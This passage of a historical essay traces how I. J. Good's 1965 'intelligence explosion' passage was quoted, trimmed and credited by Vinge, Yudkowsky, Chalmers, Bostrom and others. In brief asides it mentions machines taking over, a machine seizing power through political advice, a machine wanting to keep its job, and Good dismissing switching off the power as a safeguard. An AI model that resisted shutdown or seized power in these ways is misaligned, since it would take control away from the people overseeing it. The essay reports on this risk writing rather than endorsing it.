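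Two years later, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000) did give a reference for the feedback loop, to Vinge rather than Good. Bostrom wrote that "some authors" expected the loop to lead to a singularity, but added that improvements might become harder to find "once the low-hanging fruits have been picked". Hanson had made that objection in 1998, and Bostrom thanks him for comments. By then Bostrom had taken part in a discussion in which two other contributors mentioned Good. A writer could evidently take the argument from Vinge and leave Good out, even though Vinge had quoted Good's passage in full.

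By June 2001 Yudkowsky had turned to the problem of making an AI benevolent, which Good's proviso leaves open. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated the problem at book length, and K. Eric Drexler, whose own safety proposal Vinge had compared to Good's machine, wrote an endorsement. On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent a draft chapter on AI to extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list, according to his announcement as quoted in Hanson's reply, *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006). The chapter was for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

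Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2006) cites Good's 1965 paper directly. Yudkowsky warns that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, gives "recursive self-improvement" as the obvious reason, and refers the reader to Good. He uses the term to mean that the AI rewrites its own cognitive functions, including the ones that do the rewriting. This differs slightly from Good's passage, in which one machine designs another. Good did say just afterwards that a machine might improve itself by acquiring new equipment, but Yudkowsky added the emphasis on code.

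He cites Vinge's essay separately, on whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, so he had certainly used the essay by 2006. He could also have read Good's paper directly, since a copy had been online since September 2005 at the latest. A bare citation cannot show which he saw first.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) gave Good a more prominent place in "Three Major Singularity Schools", published that September. He complained that people were mixing up three different theories, and he gave each a modest core claim, a stronger claim and a list of advocates.

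| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise predictions | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
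| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who uses Moore's law to predict the year 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human AI will neither speed up progress nor make it unpredictable. The distinction helps sort out arguments, and with it Yudkowsky also corrects his own earlier work. In 1996 he had combined Moore's law with a feedback loop and got infinity, but he now expected the explosion to stop at physical limits.

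Yudkowsky's strong claim about the explosion sets much the same condition for a runaway as his 1998 reply to More. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which recalls Good's "critical size" of 1959. But Good's passage contains no such condition, so Yudkowsky credited him with a more precise theory than the passage gives.

The labels fit the arguments better than they fit the two men. Vinge described the feedback loop in 1993 and quoted Good to support it, and Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the idea in 1999. Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to change society in ways that nobody could imagine, which is close to the event horizon argument. Yudkowsky had some grounds for his choice, since page 47 is entirely about the limits of prediction and Vinge had left the explosion out of his basic claim in 1998. However, "Three Major Singularity Schools" does not mention that Vinge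 quoted Good. Its readers could learn Good's name and his term "intelligence explosion" but think of Vinge only as the advocate of a different theory.

On an undated overview page of his website, Yudkowsky drops Vinge's word "Singularity," complaining that it has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations," and tells readers to forget it. Without mentioning Vinge, he introduces the subject with Good, whom he describes as the "famous statistician" who coined "intelligence explosion" for the idea that an AI could rewrite itself.

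## The passage in writing on AI risk, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains the chapter where Yudkowsky cites Good. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers quoted the passage on the first page of *The Singularity*, a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers calls Good "an eminent academic" whose article was "largely unappreciated at the time". He says that most of the later discussion took place in internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. He gives no figures, but his account fits the shortage of early quotations. Singularitarians also helped prompt his own article, since he returned to the subject after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

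Chalmers quotes Good as far as "need ever make" and leaves out the proviso. He then supplies a step missing from the passage. A machine more intelligent than people will be better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. This is tidier than Good's argument, which jumps from better design to an explosion, but both assume that better designers produce more intelligent machines.

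Chalmers also requires less of the first machine than Good did. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, but it doesn't show that people can build AI+. Chalmers adds that "defeaters" such as a disaster, a deliberate ban or disinclination might stop the process. Disinclination would cover Good's science-fiction example of a machine that wants to keep its job.

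Chalmers separates this argument from the "speed explosion", the runaway in computing speed that Yudkowsky described in 1996. He credits the idea of a speed explosion to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Either explosion could happen without the other. If both happened, and each generation took two years of the machines' own time and was twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass any finite level within four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

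Chalmers credits the word "singularity" to Vinge's 1983 column, and its wider circulation to the 1993 essay and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). But he uses the word mainly for an intelligence explosion "through the recursive mechanism set out by I.J. Good". In 2007, Yudkowsky had assigned Vinge's and Good's ideas to different schools. Chalmers calls that classification useful, but he reconnects Vinge's term with Good's argument.

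### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with the same three sentences, again without the proviso. Yudkowsky remarks that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", and he turns the claim into an open problem about returns on investment, namely how much more intelligence an AI gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers had called the crucial assumption the "proportionality thesis", which says that within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The thesis would exclude the case in which each improvement is half the one before. Hanson would presumably reject the thesis, because he expected engineers to use up the easy improvements first.

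Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because some neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor for the returns on improving a mind, but says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy.

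If *k* is below one, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose an AI does work *w* on itself and gains only log(*w*), which it reinvests to reach log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are about 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvesting adds almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually, as part of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double at intervals of between a month and a year.

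Yudkowsky's case for a true explosion rests partly on the fact that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming or science in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. The point about brains is stronger, because time is a poor measure of how strong selection was, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified". For a survey of the debate he recommends a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", whose title also uses Good's term.

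Bostrom (2014) prints the passage in full in *Superintelligence*, including the proviso, and calls it "oft-quoted". He uses it to argue that progress in AI does not end at human level and may not even slow down there. He writes that Good "might have been the first" to set out the essentials, while most AI pioneers never considered machines more intelligent than people, or any danger from them. He thinks an intelligence explosion would deserve serious study even if it were known to be only moderately likely. Good had used much the same reasoning in 1970 to argue for an association to deal with the dangers.

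In 2000 Bostrom referred readers to Vinge for the feedback loop, but in his 2014 book he credited it to Good. Two pages earlier, he mentioned Vinge as the writer of a "seminal essay" that began to popularise the singularity, then dropped the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations". The change in credit does not show where he first encountered Good's words. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he had come across the ideas behind the book two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist.

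### Quotations without the proviso

Vinge kept the proviso in both versions of his essay, so he isn't responsible for the quotations that omit it. Those quotations include the word "ever", so they don't come from Good's forecast sentence, which lacks both that word and the proviso. Someone must have cut the passage itself. Several writers could have done so independently, because "need ever make" is a natural place to stop.

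The cut makes a conditional claim unconditional. Without the proviso, the claim applies to any ultraintelligent machine, docile or not, and "Thus" makes the end of human invention follow from the intelligence explosion alone. An optimist can read that as a promise, and a pessimist as a grim joke about extinction.

Chalmers and Yudkowsky both address the danger themselves. Chalmers asks how people could improve the chances of a good outcome, and Yudkowsky says that whether a powerful AI is good or bad depends strictly on its goals. The cut therefore did little harm to their arguments, but it made Good look less cautious than he was.

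In *Our Final Invention* (2013), whose title adapts Good's line, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat drew attention to the omission. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, first prints the passage with an ellipsis after "need ever make" and then restores the ending in italics. Barrat takes the ending to mean that Good did not expect people to work out how to control the machine themselves. This is a reasonable reading, although the proviso doesn't rule out that people might.

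An article from the University of Cambridge changed the line in another way, calling the machine the last invention that mankind "will ever make". This omits "need", which Clarke had considered the operative word, and turns Good's claim that people could stop inventing into a prediction that they will. The article's opening, reproduced in the blog post *This Machine Would Be The 'Last Invention' That Mankind Will Ever Make*, also says that Good wrote the 1965 paper for *New Scientist*, but the paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*. The article does mention Good's claim that human survival depends on the machine, which most people who quote the passage leave out.

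### Good's change of mind

Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist until he visited Virginia Tech after Good's death and met Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. She gave Barrat a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society honoured him as a pioneer, but that nobody read out at the ceremony.

Good wrote it in the third person. He recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, about the survival of man, and described it as a product of the Cold War. He now suspected that "extinction" would be a better word than "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

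This is good evidence, because the words are Good's own, but "suspects" is milder than Barrat's conclusion that Good believed the explosion would not end well. The fear was not new either, since Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. Barrat also quotes the 1962 essay, where Good expected intelligent machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing cheap robots. The machines would then have to give political and economic advice to compensate for these problems. Eight years later, he described how a machine could seize power through such advice. By 1998 he had changed his view of the balance between danger and benefit, but he had not withdrawn the argument for an intelligence explosion.

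Vinge had given almost the same reason in 1993 for thinking that nobody could stop the Singularity. Good might have come across Vinge's argument when Hanson invited him to comment on Vinge's idea, also in 1998. But the lines Barrat prints do not mention Vinge, and Cade had already written in 1966 about rival nations building such machines.

### The wording of the later quotations

Muehlhauser, who ran a blog called Common Sense Atheism, began reading Less Wrong, a website on rationality that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, in about the middle of 2010. He recalls in *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, that he first encountered the intelligence explosion there, in Good's words. He did not yet know what "the Singularity" was. He writes that the paragraph "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed.

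He spent a week looking for counterarguments and a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He later left his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley and became executive director of the Singularity Institute. The version he quotes has no proviso, but he saw the danger anyway because he already thought, from reading David Hume and the psychologist Joshua Greene, that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values.

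So the passage could change a reader's life even without Vinge's essay. Vinge may still have had an indirect influence, because he had made Yudkowsky a singularitarian, and Yudkowsky's writing led to the website. Muehlhauser doesn't say which page he found the quotation on.

But Muehlhauser puts an ellipsis after "left far behind", where Vinge dropped Good's reference numbers without marking the gap. Whoever added the ellipsis had probably seen Good's paper or an excerpt made from it. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the transcript of a talk, has dots in square brackets at the same place. By February 2011, however, Muehlhauser was hosting a copy of Good's paper on his own blog, with the numbers intact. He may have taken the quotation from that copy when he told his story. If so, the ellipsis is not evidence of what he saw on Less Wrong in 2010.

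Uziel Awret's *Introduction* opened a journal issue on Chalmers's article and ends its quotation of Good's passage at the same word as Chalmers. The next sentence, on Vinge's "1983 opinion article", matches a sentence by Chalmers word for word, so Awret almost certainly took the quotation from Chalmers. He also says that Good predicted a "technological singularity", a term Good did not use.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a chapter on the history of AI safety, quotes the passage with its proviso and without the reference numbers, so the quotation could come from either Good's paper or a corrected version of Vinge's quotation. The chapter adds that Good later says the machine would "transform society in an unimaginable way". Those words come from the part of the forecast that Vinge cut off, so Burden and colleagues must have used Good's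 paper or a longer extract from it.

| Work | Last words quoted | After "left far behind" | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | "need ever make" | Gap not marked | Unclear |
| Awret | "need ever make" | Gap not marked | Chalmers |
| Facing the Intelligence Explosion | "need ever make" | Ellipsis | Good's paper or an extract |
| Yudkowsky | "need ever make" | Gap not marked | Unclear |
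| Barrat | Proviso, restored separately | Gap not marked | Good's paper, which he quotes at length |
| Bostrom | Proviso | Gap not marked | Unclear |
| Burden and colleagues | Proviso | Gap not marked | Good's paper or a longer extract |

None of these quotations has the doubled "any" or the joined-on forecast sentence, as Hanson's 1998 quotation did. That does not settle the unclear cases, since a quotation without these errors could come from either Vinge's essay or Good's paper. Chalmers had certainly used Vinge's essay, because he cites it for Ulam's report about von Neumann. He also mentions Good's forecast of a machine by 2000, which Vinge prints directly below the passage. Vinge is a likely source for Chalmers, but Chalmers could have found both the passage and the forecast in Good's paper, which was online by then.

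### Who gets the credit

Historians and commentators usually credit Vinge with spreading the word "singularity", which is different from spreading Good's passage. Burden and colleagues write that the term caught on only with the 1993 essay, and that Vinge "draws heavily" on Good and sketches more of the consequences. "Heavily" is too strong, because Vinge describes the feedback loop himself before he mentions Good.

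Other writers leave out one of the two men. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the passage without the proviso and does not name Vinge. *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a tribute on the blog Noahpinion after Vinge's death in 2024, credits von Neumann with the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion and Vinge with nearly everything else in the debate. It does not mention Good, although Vinge's essay does. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces artificial superintelligence to Good and Turing. Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, a safeguard that Good dismissed in 1970.

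Academic authors had a reason to cite Good rather than Vinge. Good was a distinguished statistician who had worked with Turing, while Vinge was best known for science fiction. Burden and colleagues report that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Chalmers suspected that the speculative flavour of the singularity had put academics off. A scholar who found Good's passage in Vinge's essay could look up the 1965 paper and cite only that, which is ordinary scholarly practice anyway. If many did, reference lists understate Vinge's role.

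For the same reason, more citations of Good's paper after 1993 would not prove that Vinge caused them. The number of papers on AI has grown enormously, and anyone with a web browser has been able to read Good's own text since 2005 at the latest. Readers could also find the passage in later works. The Australian National University counts 427 citations of Chalmers's article. Many of the people who cited it may have no interest in Good, but all of them could find the passage on the article's first page. Bostrom's book, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, reached a wider public. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* lists Good's three sentences, including the proviso, among the quotations from the book.
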